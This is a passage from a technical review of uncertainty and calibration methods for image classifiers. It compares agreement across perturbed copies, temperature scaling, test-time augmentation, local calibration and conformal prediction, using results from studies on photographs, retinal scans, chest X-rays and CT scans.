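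The certificate is very cautious because it allows for the worst possible direction of movement, so it covers few images for some networks. At β = 5%, it covered 63.5% of STL-10 images for vision transformers but only 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images for convolutional networks. It also applies only to the six operations used to set the threshold.

The network classified certified images correctly more often because they have large margins. The certificate is a threshold on the margin, so it cannot distinguish between two images with equal margins. A husky that the network misclassifies as a wolf with a large margin can also receive a certificate.

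### Tests on clean images

Kalita and Singh's main comparison used four convolutional networks, all pretrained on ImageNet, and four datasets. For each dataset, they froze the network's weights and trained only a new last layer. They ran each of the 16 combinations with three seeds and tried to detect errors among 1,000 unaltered test images per run. Their consistency score gives equal weight to agreement and to how little the confidence changes across the six copies. The table shows AUROC for error detection.

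| Score | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Landscapes and streets | Retinal scans | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.883 | 0.950 | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.876 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.883 | 0.951 | 0.892 | 0.778 | 0.876 |
| Consistency score | 0.802 | 0.918 | 0.861 | 0.693 | 0.819 |
| Agreement alone | 0.737 | 0.766 | 0.683 | 0.616 | 0.700 |

Temperature scaling left the ranking almost unchanged, as expected. The consistency score did worse than confidence in all 16 combinations, by 0.057 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.043 to 0.073. It also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Adding agreement to a model that used confidence and margin changed its AUROC by 0.001.

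Agreement is weak partly because it uses only six copies. An image without perfect agreement can score at most 5/6. Mean agreement on STL-10 was about 0.976, so at least 85% of the images must have had perfect agreement, and agreement cannot rank those images against each other. The consistency score does better partly because changes in confidence break the ties. A larger or more varied set of copies should help, but in a test with 13 networks on CIFAR-10, agreement under mirroring and small shifts still reached only 0.742, against 0.865 for confidence.

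Stronger perturbations did not help either. On 14 networks trained end to end on CIFAR-10, raising all six operations to their highest strength lowered the consistency score's AUROC from 0.903 to 0.755, while that of ordinary confidence stayed at 0.920. Kalita and Singh also tried other measures of the change in confidence and different weights for the score's two parts. On the frozen networks, no version came within 0.04 of ordinary confidence's AUROC.

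The main experiments covered only small images, six mild operations and 1,000 test images per run. On STL-10, where the convolutional networks were about 95% accurate, that meant only about 50 errors per run. Averaging over many runs makes the overall deficit fairly certain, but there may be exceptions with other operations or larger images. Kalita and Singh found that consistency adds information when noise or an attack has distorted the confidence.

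### Averaged predictions did better

One score based on copies beat ordinary confidence. Kalita and Singh averaged the probabilities over mirrored and slightly shifted versions of each image and used the confidence of the average as the score. The next table gives the AUROC for three groups of networks. Kalita and Singh did not report the averaged score for the transformers.

| Networks | Confidence | Averaged prediction | Consistency score | Agreement alone |
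|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.939 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| 13 with a new last layer | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Vision transformers | 0.891 | – | 0.855 | 0.707 |

The gain of 0.019 on the fully trained networks is similar to what Bahat and Shakhnarovich found on most of their datasets. It also contradicts Kalita and Singh's prediction, written down beforehand, that no score of this type would beat confidence on clean images. They explain that averaging improves the estimate of the class probabilities, while agreement is a noisier measure of the same quantity.

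That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The averaged prediction, like agreement, depends only on the original logits and their movements, so the argument about redundancy also applies to it. If averaging helps, it may be because mirroring and shifting move the logits of correct and wrong predictions differently, or because softmax confidence is not the best score computable from the original logits. Kalita and Singh measured movements only for their six operations on frozen networks, so their data cannot distinguish between these reasons.

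Averaging also assumes, as Medeiros states, that the expected prediction over the copies is close to the prediction for the original. If the two were equal, averaging over many copies would reproduce the original prediction. Averaging therefore helps only when the differences are small and improve the prediction more often than they worsen it. On the three medical datasets in that study, the differences were large and mostly harmful.

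### Larger photographs and chest X-rays

In *SpatialUQ*, Mahbub, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested a related score on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They took four quarters and a central crop from each photograph, enlarged them and averaged the network's predictions for them. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between this average and the prediction for the whole photograph. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. A quarter of a photograph often doesn't show the object, so these crops change the input much more than a slight blur does.

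On three networks, the crop score detected errors with an AUROC between 0.641 and 0.717, far below the 0.913 to 0.923 of ordinary confidence. A weighted combination of these two scores and two others reached 0.917 to 0.937. This gain suggests that the crops add information a single prediction lacks, and Mahbub and colleagues report that leaving out the crop score made the combination worse. But one of the other scores was the entropy of the single prediction, so part of the gain may not depend on the crops. The largest improvement, from 0.913 to 0.936, came on the network where the crop score alone was weakest.

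Mahbub and colleagues' results on chest X-rays seem to favour crops much more strongly. They counted an X-ray as a failure if its Brier score fell in the worst quarter. For a network covering 14 findings, the crop score predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.401 for confidence and 0.400 for confidence after temperature scaling. The entropy of the single prediction scored only 0.177, which they describe as close to chance.

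However, an AUROC of 0.177 is far from chance. The ranking is mostly backwards, and reversing it gives 0.823, which is better than the crop score. Combining all four scores gave 0.832. Removing entropy from the combination lowered the AUROC by 0.044, but removing the crop score lowered it by only 0.005, so the single run already contained most of the information. The crop score had the practical advantage that its ranking did not need reversing, whereas an engineer would need labelled X-rays to discover that the entropy ranking did.

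### Stable but wrong

Agreement can't expose a wrong prediction that stays the same on every perturbed copy. Such predictions were common on the retinal scans, where the ResNet-18's agreement exceeded its accuracy by about 28 points. Kalita and Singh track this problem by subtracting the mean consistency score from the accuracy. The difference was −0.30 for the ResNet-18 on the retinal scans and between −0.01 and −0.07 for ResNet-18s on the three sets of ordinary photographs.

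The gap occurred even without ImageNet training, although features learned from photographs of animals and cars might be stable on retinal scans without being useful. A network trained only on retinal scans still had a gap of −0.21. When Kalita and Singh stopped its training when it was about as accurate as the frozen network, its gap was −0.33, slightly larger than the frozen network's. For the network trained on ImageNet, training the last layer for longer made no difference, but retraining the whole network raised accuracy to 74% and halved the gap to −0.16.

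A mismatch in class frequencies between the training and test sets explained more. Of the training scans, 47% were normal and only 8% showed drusen (small deposits under the retina), whereas all four classes were equally common in the test set. The network had learned to predict drusen rarely and correctly classified only 12% of the drusen scans. Its wrong answers for these scans were as stable under perturbation as its other answers, presumably because the bias towards common classes affects the copies as much as the original.

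A standard correction for this adds to each logit the logarithm of the ratio of the class's share in the test data to its share in the training data. For drusen this adds ln(0.25/0.080), or 1.14, and for normal scans it subtracts 0.64. A scan that the network had called normal, with a normal logit less than 1.77 above its drusen logit, now counts as drusen unless another class has a higher corrected logit. Across 33 runs with convolutional networks, the correction raised the share of drusen recognised from 14% to 53% and shrank the average gap by about 40%, from −0.264 to −0.162.

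The correction assumes that the engineer knows how common each class is in the new data. When Kalita and Singh estimated the frequencies from unlabelled test scans, the gap shrank only to −0.224. Temperature scaling could not have helped with the missed drusen, because it never changes the predicted class.

They also produced the same failure on purpose by removing 98% of the bird and cat pictures from the CIFAR-10 training data and training a new last layer on the rest. The network then recognised only 9% of birds and cats, but its agreement on these pictures was still 0.82. The gap grew from −0.060 to −0.175, and correcting for class frequencies reduced it to −0.083.

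On the retinal scans, about 60% of the gap remains unexplained, though some of that follows from how the gap is defined. The gap is negative whenever a network's error rate exceeds the instability of its predictions across the perturbed copies, and mild changes cause little instability in any network. A large negative gap is a good reason to check class frequencies and per-class accuracy, but it doesn't identify which predictions are wrong.

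### Testing a claim about individual predictions

A low ECE does not show that a score is reliable for individual inputs, since a constant score can have an ECE of zero. A direct test is to take labelled images with nearly the same confidence, say between 0.94 and 0.96, and split them by agreement. If the network is right on 96% of the images with high agreement and 90% of those with low agreement, agreement adds information at that confidence level.

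Such a test needs many images. With 280 in each group, it has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 96% and 90%. Low agreement is rare among confident predictions, so finding 280 cases may take thousands of images at that confidence level alone. Error-detection AUROC uses the data more efficiently because it compares images at all confidence levels. However, the evaluation has to include ordinary confidence as a baseline, and preferably measure how much agreement improves on it.

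Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) give a good example of such a test in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and looked for false alarms there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were wrong, so there were many errors to detect. For each flagged finding, they recorded how far the logit lay above the decision threshold, which serves as the margin, and how much the probability changed when they mirrored the X-ray.

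The margin was the best single signal in five of the six combinations of network and site, with an AUROC between 0.646 and 0.685. In the sixth, stability under mirroring had an AUROC of 0.616, compared with 0.607 for the margin. The design put mirroring at a disadvantage because the networks had trained on mirrored X-rays and their probabilities were already averaged over each X-ray and its mirror image, so the margin also benefited from the mirrored copy.

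Chapagai and colleagues mainly studied heat maps of the regions that influenced a prediction, and their results show why the baseline matters. In Hanoi, a score for how strongly the heat map concentrated on the chest detected one network's false alarms with an AUROC of 0.618, which is better than chance. But adding this score to margin and mirroring lowered the combined AUROC by 0.023. They had fitted the weights for combining the scores at the first hospital, where predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, whereas in Hanoi such predictions were less often wrong.

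The 0.618 also depended partly on which findings the network had flagged. Within a single finding, the typical AUROC in Hanoi was only 0.53. Agreement could be misleading in the same way. If cropping changes predictions more often for bougainvilleas than for roses, and the network also makes more errors on bougainvilleas, agreement will detect errors across the whole dataset without helping anyone decide which bougainvillea predictions to trust. Computing AUROC within each class as well would reveal this.

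### Sending doubtful pixels to a person

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* measures how many errors remain when software hands its most doubtful pixels to a person. On the retinal vessels, handing over 12% of the pixels, chosen by variance and closeness to the decision boundary, reduced the error rate among the remaining pixels from 6.4% to 2.9%. Handing over the most variable 25% of pixels in every photograph reduced it to 1.3%.

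Temperature scaling left the ranking of pixels unchanged, with an AUROC of 0.881 before and after, and raised ECE from 0.035 to 0.039. The paper concludes that calibration is the wrong target for deciding what a person should check. That conclusion is sound for any rule that depends only on the ranking.

However, the experiment does not show that the extra runs were necessary, because it includes no result for ranking pixels by a single run's confidence. The main comparison assigns the single run an AUROC of 0.500, the value for guessing, even though its output includes a probability for every pixel. Errors in this task cluster along vessel edges, where a single run's confidence is probably low as well.

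The dropout results suggest that confidence would have been a strong baseline. Thresholding the dropout score alone sent 33% of pixels to a person and reduced the error rate among the rest from 6.6% to 4.8%. Weighting the score by closeness to the decision boundary sent only 11% and reduced the error rate to 3.4%. The paper also gives two AUROCs for 30 dropout runs, 0.722 and 0.838, so the advantage of altered copies over dropout could be as small as 0.04. All these figures come from 20 test photographs.

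### Local calibration

Local calibration asks whether confidence matches accuracy among similar inputs. It lies between ECE, which averages over everything with a similar confidence, and the reliability of a single prediction, which nobody can measure. Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, define the local calibration error of an input x as

```
LCE(x) = | Σ_i k(x, x_i) · (conf_i − correct_i) / Σ_i k(x, x_i) |
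```

The sums run over labelled examples in the same confidence bin as x, and correct_i is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The weight k(x, x_i) is large when the two inputs are similar. For photographs, Luo and colleagues measured similarity using a second network's internal features. The bandwidth determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. A very wide bandwidth weights all examples in the bin equally, which gives the ordinary gap used in ECE. If the bandwidth is very narrow, the result depends on a single neighbour and is mostly noise.

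For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the best-calibrated bin had an ordinary gap of only 0.0061, but the average local error of its images was 0.0411. Luo and colleagues conclude that the network was overconfident in some regions and underconfident in others, and that these errors cancelled out. Chance accounts for part of the difference. If a neighbourhood has an effective sample size of 100 images and the network is right 90% of the time on such images, random variation alone produces an average gap of about 0.024, even with perfect calibration. One could measure this effect by drawing artificial labels that match the stated confidences and recomputing the local error.

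Their results for groups of people are more convincing. They trained networks to recognise hair colour in photographs of faces and measured the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin for any hair type, such as straight, wavy or receding. Temperature scaling raised this worst gap from 0.407 to 0.532, while ECE rose only from 1.8% to 2.0%. A local correction, which replaces each confidence with the weighted accuracy of similar examples in its bin, reduced the worst gap to 0.165. Its ECE was the highest of the three, at 2.8%, so choosing by ECE would have ruled out the method with the smallest worst gap.

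Luo and colleagues also tested whether local calibration improves decisions. A program can say "unsure" and take a small penalty u, or give an answer and risk a larger penalty w if it is wrong. If its confidence p is accurate, the average penalty for answering is (1 − p) · w, so it should answer only if p is above 1 − u/w. When w is ten times u, the threshold is 0.9. On ImageNet, the local correction led to better decisions than temperature scaling over a wide range of penalty ratios.

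Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2026), in *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, extend the idea to the probabilities of all classes. They require the predicted probabilities of every input to be close to the class frequencies among its neighbours, and prove that a network that does this will have a low ECE, apart from sampling error. A high ECE is therefore evidence of poor local calibration, but a network can also have a low ECE when its local calibration is poor, because opposite errors can cancel within a bin.

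Networks tend to be badly calibrated on unusual inputs that have few close neighbours, a problem called proximity bias. One method, designed partly to address this, trains a small additional network to produce new features and new logits, and penalises the distance between its probabilities and the local class frequencies. It had the lowest average local error on all three image datasets in the study, ahead of temperature scaling and five other corrections. It also raised accuracy, for instance from 67.0% to 68.8% on CIFAR-100, so part of the improvement in its probabilities comes from better predictions.

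Neither team used agreement, but their measures would suit it well. An engineer could apply temperature scaling, treat two images as similar if they have nearly the same agreement, and compute the local error. If agreement contains information that confidence lacks, the scaled network will be overconfident on images with low agreement and underconfident on those with high agreement. The engineer would need a lot of labelled data to detect this reliably. For one dataset of tissue images, Barbera and colleagues used half of the original training images, about 82,500, as test data because smaller samples would not have given meaningful calibration measurements.

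## How many labels each method needs, and how to combine them

Some labels are hard to get. A person can label a photograph of a husky in seconds, but confirming that a dark spot on the skin is a melanoma takes a biopsy. A hospital may therefore have only 100 labelled images for checking a network, rather than the 5,000 researchers often use. Tao and colleagues argue that agreement suits such cases. Temperature scaling needs a labelled validation set, whereas an engineer can compute agreement without any labels, using copies made with the crops and flips from training.

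They illustrate the claim with one CIFAR-10 test image that a ResNet-50 misclassified with a confidence of 0.997. Temperature scaling, fitted on a validation set, lowered the confidence only to 0.903. Agreement was much lower, whether they made the copies with the training changes, included colour jitter or added noise to the logits.

One image is not enough to tell which method is better calibrated. If the network is right on 90% of the images with an adjusted confidence of 0.9, this may be one of the 10% it gets wrong. To judge agreement, we would also need to know how far it falls on the images the network gets right. Adding noise to the logits also lowered the confidence, even though the noise adds no information about the image, so the drop alone is not evidence that agreement detected the error.

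Tao and colleagues did not vary the number of labels in their main experiments or appendices. They used 5,000 validation images for each CIFAR dataset and 10,000 for ImageNet to choose the kind and strength of the noise. The version that needs no labels, agreement across training crops and flips, did worse than temperature scaling. How much worse temperature scaling gets with only 100 labels remains an open question.

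### How precisely a temperature can be fitted

Suppose that every validation example has two classes and a margin of 4, and that the correct temperature is 2, which gives a confidence of 0.881. The precision of the fit depends on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If one treats the loss as a function of 1/T, the curvature from one example is the variance of its logits under the scaled probabilities. With two classes and a margin m, this is m² · p · (1 − p), where p is the confidence, so n examples give

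```
standard error of 1/T ≈ 1 / √( n · m² · p · (1 − p) )
```

With 100 labels, the standard error of 1/T is 0.077. The table shows the range within one standard error of the correct value. The fitted value falls in this range about two-thirds of the time.

| Labels | Fitted temperature | Confidence at a margin of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.64 to 2.56 | 0.83 to 0.92 |
| 100 | 1.73 to 2.37 | 0.84 to 0.91 |
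| 1,000 | 1.91 to 2.10 | 0.87 to 0.89 |
| 5,000 | 1.96 to 2.04 | 0.88 to 0.89 |

A hundred labels are enough for a rough correction, and going beyond 1,000 gains little. But real margins vary, which makes some examples more useful than others. At a temperature of 2, an example with a margin of 20 adds about 1% as much curvature as one with a margin of 4, because the network is almost never wrong at a margin of 20. A very accurate network therefore needs more labels than this calculation gives.

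An error in the fitted temperature affects every input. If the fit gives 1.73 instead of 2, every confidence is too high, and fitting on more labels corrects them all. Agreement has a separate sampling error for each input, which only more copies can reduce. With 20 copies and an agreement of 0.9, this error is 0.067, about twice the error in confidence from a temperature fitted on 100 labels.

Both methods can also be biased. One temperature may not suit every confidence level, even with more labels. Agreement can be too high or too low on average, and it was far too high on the retinal scans. Adding copies doesn't change this bias, and the engineer can detect it only by comparing agreement with labels.

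### Temperature scaling with few labels in practice

*Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026) tested how the number of labels affects temperature scaling on CIFAR-10. It refitted the temperature of a small Swin Transformer on random subsets of 5,000 labelled images. The average ECE was 1.1% with all 5,000 labels and 2.4% with 250. Going from 2,500 to 5,000 labels changed the average ECE by less than 0.01 points. Two methods that fit a correction in two dimensions had about the same ECE as temperature scaling with 5,000 labels, but their ECE was 3.4% and 3.5% with 250.

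*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tested even fewer labels on Laya, a model that makes several types of decision. Temperature scaling gave an average ECE of 8.9% with 10 labelled items per type and 7.8% with 320. A few dozen labels were enough to fit the temperature almost fully, but a single temperature could not remove the rest of the error. Guo, Tao and colleagues saw temperature scaling plateau in the same way for a ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, while their margin-based temperature kept improving with more labels.

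These results weaken the case for using agreement when labels are scarce. Temperature scaling usually needs only a few hundred labels, and its remaining errors come mostly from applying the same temperature to every input.

### Adding copies to a fitted temperature

An engineer doesn't have to choose between the two methods. Hekler, Brinker and Buettner (2023) combined them in *Test Time Augmentation Meets Post-hoc Calibration*. They first fit the temperature in the usual way, on unaltered validation images. For each new image, the network then runs on the original and four altered copies. Software averages the five lists of logits and applies the fitted temperature to the average:

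```
p = softmax( (z_original + z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_4) / (5 · T) )
```

Each copy combines random changes from a fixed set: a horizontal flip, a rotation of up to 10 degrees, a zoom of up to 10%, a small change in brightness and a slight warp. The team used the same standard settings without tuning them to the dataset or the network. They tried the procedure with temperature scaling and three other corrections, including isotonic regression, which fits a step-shaped curve from confidence to accuracy.

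They tested nine networks common in medical imaging: five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, two DenseNets and two VGG networks, all pretrained on ImageNet. They used the two CIFAR datasets and skin images from Queensland, Vienna and Barcelona. On the skin images, the networks had to distinguish melanomas from nevi, or moles, and a biopsy had confirmed every diagnosis. They set aside 1,000 skin images for validation and another 1,000 for testing, and half of each set were melanomas.

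The table gives the averages over the nine networks for temperature scaling without and with copies.

| Test images | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature | 96.9% | 0.6% | 0.047 | 0.097 |
| CIFAR-10 | Temperature and copies | 97.1% | 0.4% | 0.043 | 0.088 |
| CIFAR-100 | Temperature | 84.3% | 2.6% | 0.226 | 0.564 |
| CIFAR-100 | Temperature and copies | 85.2% | 2.3% | 0.215 | 0.529 |
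| Skin | Temperature | 85.1% | 2.7% | 0.212 | 0.343 |
| Skin | Temperature and copies | 86.9% | 3.3% | 0.193 | 0.317 |

The Brier score and the NLL improved on every dataset, but ECE on the skin images got slightly worse. The same happened with all three other corrections. The 0.6-point rise in ECE is smaller than the standard deviation between networks, which was about one point.

To test how many labels the combination needs, Hekler and colleagues refitted each correction on 10% to 100% of the skin validation set. Temperature scaling still worked well with only 100 images, with or without the perturbed copies. Isotonic regression became substantially worse as the set shrank. The copies lowered its error at every size, but it still needed labels.

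They measured this with the Brier score, which changes very little when confidences are slightly wrong. If a fit on 100 labels makes every confidence wrong by 0.03, the Brier score of a two-class network rises by only 2 · 0.03², or 0.0018. A flat curve therefore shows that the predictions remained about as useful, but it doesn't show that they remained equally well calibrated.

### Skin images from other hospitals

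The copies helped more when the test images differed from the validation images. The team altered the CIFAR test sets with 19 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five strengths. Calibration worsened as the corruption got stronger, but adding copies improved both ECE and the Brier score for each correction method. On CIFAR-100, ECE improved for every type of corruption.

They also tested skin images from New York and Sydney, taken with different equipment. Using the copies substantially lowered the Brier score and the NLL on both sets. For a ResNet-34 on the 830 New York images, they simulated referring a case to a dermatologist when the confidence was below a threshold. The table gives the accuracy on the images that were not referred, followed by the number of those images.

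| Threshold | Temperature | Temperature and copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.715 (794) | 0.737 (787) |
| 0.80 | 0.752 (540) | 0.787 (540) |
| 0.95 | 0.838 (130) | 0.857 (119) |

At a threshold of 0.80, the combination kept as many images as temperature scaling alone and got about 19 more of them right. Most of this gain probably comes from better answers rather than better selection, because the combination was already 2.2 points more accurate at a threshold of 0.55, where the network kept almost every image.

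The copies made the badly shifted network somewhat safer, but still not safe to rely on. It remained overconfident, since it was right on less than 80% of the images to which it assigned a confidence above 0.80. Nevi made up 74% of the New York images, so labeling every image a nevus would have given a higher overall accuracy than the network's, though it would have missed every melanoma.

None of these results concern agreement itself, because Hekler and colleagues use only the averaged logits.

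### Why the order of averaging and fitting matters

Hekler and colleagues fit the temperature to single runs and then apply it to averages. Rahaman and Thiery (2020) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* why this order can cause trouble. They studied ensembles of 30 separately trained networks, not copies of an input, but the arithmetic of averaging probabilities is the same. These are their results on CIFAR-100:

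| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single network, uncorrected | 70.8% | 9.8% |
| Average of uncorrected networks | 78.4% | 5.9% |
| Single network with its own temperature | 70.8% | 2.1% |
| Average of networks with their own temperatures | 78.4% | 13.2% |
| Average corrected with one temperature | 78.4% | 3.4% |

Averaging well-calibrated networks gave the worst calibration in the table. After each network was scaled with its own temperature, its mean confidence was close to its accuracy of about 71%. The largest probability in an average can't exceed the average of the largest probabilities, so the ensemble's mean confidence was at most about 71%. But the ensemble was right 78.4% of the time, so it was underconfident. Averaging the unscaled networks had seemed to improve calibration only because they were overconfident.

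For two classes, Rahaman and Thiery derive the size of the effect exactly. They measure overconfidence as the squared error of the predicted probability minus the squared error one would expect if that probability were true. With equal weights, their result amounts to

```
overconfidence of the average = average overconfidence − 2 · variance
```

The variance is calculated across the members' predicted probabilities for each input, then averaged over inputs. Averaging the members' predictions changes nothing if they always agree exactly, but the more they differ, the more it lowers confidence, whether or not the confidence was too high.

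They therefore recommend averaging first and then fitting one temperature to the averages, which they call pool-then-calibrate. This worked with very few labels. With 950 CIFAR-10 images for training and only 50 for validation, the ECE was 3.3%, compared with 13.9% for the uncorrected average. The ECE varied with the choice of the 50 images, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The fitted temperature was consistently below 1 because averaging had lowered the confidence and a correction was needed to raise it. Fitting the temperature on training images, to avoid setting labels aside, did not work, even when the team altered those images first.

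Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, came to a similar conclusion on image, graph, table and text data. Fitting one temperature to the ensemble's joint prediction was generally better than fitting one for each network. Applying the joint temperature before averaging the probabilities or after made little difference, although only the former can change the predicted class.

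When logits are averaged, as in the method of Hekler and colleagues, dividing by the temperature T before or after averaging gives the same result. Calibration depends on which logits T was fitted to. On the skin images, averaging over the copies raised accuracy by 1.8 points. A temperature fitted to single runs leaves the average underconfident unless its mean confidence rises by as much, which may be why ECE increased there.

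The remedy needs no extra labels. The engineer makes the same four copies of each validation image, averages their logits and fits the temperature to the averages. For 1,000 validation images, this takes 4,000 additional runs. This version probably helps with copies, but Hekler and colleagues did not test it.

### Fitting a weight for each copy

With more labels, one can also fit a weight for each copy. Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation* for two networks that read CT scans, one for pulmonary embolisms (clots in the lungs) and the other for bleeding in the skull. They made 18 altered copies of each scan, using six types of change at three strengths, and fitted one weight per copy. They then mixed the weighted average with the original prediction, much as Conde and colleagues had done. Unlike the earlier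 method, this one can change the predicted class if the average is clearly more confident. Fitting used 1,838 labelled scans for embolisms and 2,174 for bleeding.

| Method | Embolism: ECE | Embolism: Brier score | Bleeding: ECE | Bleeding: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.239 | 0.231 | 0.051 | 0.081 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.242 | 0.231 | 0.032 | 0.076 |
| Plain average | 0.161 | 0.198 | 0.058 | 0.079 |
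| Fitted weights and mixing | 0.109 | 0.185 | 0.029 | 0.074 |

On bleeding, the fitted weights were hardly better than temperature scaling, which needs one run instead of 19. On embolisms they scored far better, but temperature scaling was the wrong correction for this network. Only 24% of the scans showed an embolism, and the uncorrected scores are about what they would be if the network gave most scans a risk close to 0.5. A temperature can only move a risk towards 0.5 or away from it, so it cannot turn 0.5 into 0.24.

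Le and colleagues did not test Platt scaling, which fits an offset as well as a scale. It could lower all the predicted risks, and its two parameters would be easy to fit on 1,838 labels. A program that gave every patient a risk of 24% would have had an ECE near zero and a Brier score of about 0.182, slightly better than the best result in the table. The copies corrected part of the network's error about the average risk, but they did not make it good at finding embolisms. The network's AUROC for distinguishing scans with an embolism from those without was about 0.65 before the correction, and fitting weights did not improve it.

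A hospital could apply temperature scaling to commercial software that outputs only probabilities by using the logarithms of the probabilities as logits, although Le and colleagues describe temperature scaling as requiring access to the model's internals. They present their own method as suitable for such software.

### From agreement to a probability

If the engineer wants to use agreement itself as a probability, she can fit a curve from agreement to accuracy. The simplest smooth choice is the logistic curve of Platt scaling, with two fitted numbers, a and b:

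```
P(correct) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(a + b · A) ) )
```

A is the agreement. She could instead sort the images into groups and use each group's accuracy, or fit a step-shaped curve by isotonic regression. More flexible curves need more labels. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* gives a rough idea of how many, although its curves adjust ordinary confidence rather than agreement. To cut the published ECE by more than 35%, temperature scaling needed 10 labels per decision type, Platt scaling 20, a histogram 40 and isotonic regression 80. Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling from 40 labels on, and with 320 it reached an ECE of 4.6%, compared with 7.8% for temperature scaling.

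Agreement makes some of these curves harder to fit, because most images have the same score. Suppose the engineer has 200 labelled photographs. On 160 of them, all 20 copies agree with the original, and the network is right on 152 (95%, with a standard error of 1.7 points). On the other 40, it is right on 24 (60%, with a standard error of 7.7 points). With 200 labels, the engineer can use only about two groups, because splitting the 40 photographs further would leave too few in each.

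She can also put both signals into one curve by adding a term for the margin:

```
P(correct) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(a + b · A + c · m) ) )
```

This has only three fitted numbers. If b is close to zero, agreement adds nothing beyond the margin, and she can stop making copies. Kalita and Singh's tests on clean images suggest that this will often happen.

### Prediction sets built on copies

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes instead of one class with a confidence, and it guarantees a limit on the probability that the set omits the correct class. The engineer picks this limit α, such as 5%, and computes for each of n labelled images a score that is high when the network ranks the correct class low. One common score is the total probability of the classes ranked above the correct one, plus a random share of the correct class's own probability. The threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th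 lowest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new image, the set contains every class that would score below the threshold if it were the correct one.

If the new images come from the same source as the labelled ones, the set contains the right class at least 95% of the time on average. This holds for any number of labels, but with fewer than 19 at α = 5%, or fewer than 99 at α = 1%, the threshold is infinite and every set contains all the classes. Coverage also varies with the labelled images the engineer happened to collect, by about 2 percentage points with 100 labels and 0.7 with 1,000. The guarantee is an average over images, so it can't be used to judge how reliable any particular set is.

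A better ranking of the classes makes the prediction sets smaller. Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction*, averaged the logits over altered copies of each image before computing the conformal scores. They used 20% of the labelled images to fit a weight for each type of alteration and the rest to set the threshold. Using the same images for both steps could break the coverage guarantee, because the weights would fit those images better than new ones.

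The table shows the average number of classes in a set at α = 5% for ResNet-50 networks. There were 25,000 labelled images for ImageNet, 50,000 for iNaturalist (10,000 species) and about 2,900 for CUB-Birds (200 types of bird).

| Images | No copies | Flip and crop, plain average | 12 changes, plain average | 12 changes, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5.64 | 4.91 | 5.32 | 4.89 |
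| iNaturalist | 7.99 | 6.45 | 7.07 | 6.68 |
| CUB-Birds | 3.62 | 3.25 | 3.12 | 3.57 |

The plain average over a flip and a crop did about as well as the fitted weights, and it needs no labels beyond those for the threshold. Fitting the weights helped with the longer list of changes, some of which, such as inverting the colours, can do harm. On CUB-Birds, with only about 580 images for fitting, the plain average gave smaller sets than the fitted weights did. Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues also found on ImageNet that the fitted weights helped more as the number of labels grew.

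The copies often moved the right class up the ranking when it was far from the top, for instance from 200th place to 100th. The smaller sets do not come from detecting unstable answers, since only 3% of the sets that shrank belonged to images where the top answer changed from wrong to right. On ImageNet photographs with added corruption, the copies still made the sets smaller, but the sets missed the target coverage with or without the copies.

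### Classifying without any labelled images

CLIP, a vision-language model, can classify images for a new task without labelled examples. It compares an image with a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a husky", and picks the closest match. An engineer who uses it this way may have no labels for fitting a temperature, so agreement across perturbed copies looks especially attractive.

Test-time prompt tuning uses many altered copies of each photograph to adapt the model to it. It runs CLIP on the copies, keeps the most confident predictions, and adjusts the text prompt, stored as a list of numbers, to make their average more certain. The adjusted model then classifies the original photograph. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, measured the effect on ten image datasets. Average accuracy rose from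 63.4% to 64.6%, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 4.67% to 11.67%.

The tuning pushes the copies towards the same confident answer, whether or not that answer is right. It lowered the entropy of the predictions by 0.50 for correct answers and by 0.44 for wrong ones. The tuning thus removes much of the disagreement between copies that might have warned of an error.

Choi and colleagues use the copies as a target for the original prediction instead. Their loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

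```
loss = Σ_k p̄_k · log( p̄_k / p_k )
```

Here p is the prediction for the original photograph and p̄ is the average prediction over the copies. If the copies disagree, p̄ is spread over several classes, and matching it lowers the confidence. Before averaging, each copy's prediction gets its own temperature, which falls linearly from 10 at a confidence of 0 to 0.1 at a confidence of 1. Predictions with a confidence above about 0.91 therefore become sharper, and the others become flatter.

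This lowered the average ECE to 3.65% and raised accuracy to 65.7%. The entropy of wrong answers now rose by 0.14, while that of correct answers still fell by 0.25. Without the separate temperatures, ECE was 6.18%, higher than for CLIP without any tuning, so the result depends heavily on them. Choi and colleagues used the same two limits, 10 and 0.1, for all datasets and did not test how sensitive the results are to them. The improvement over plain CLIP was uneven. On satellite images, for example, ECE rose from 7.40% to 9.56%.

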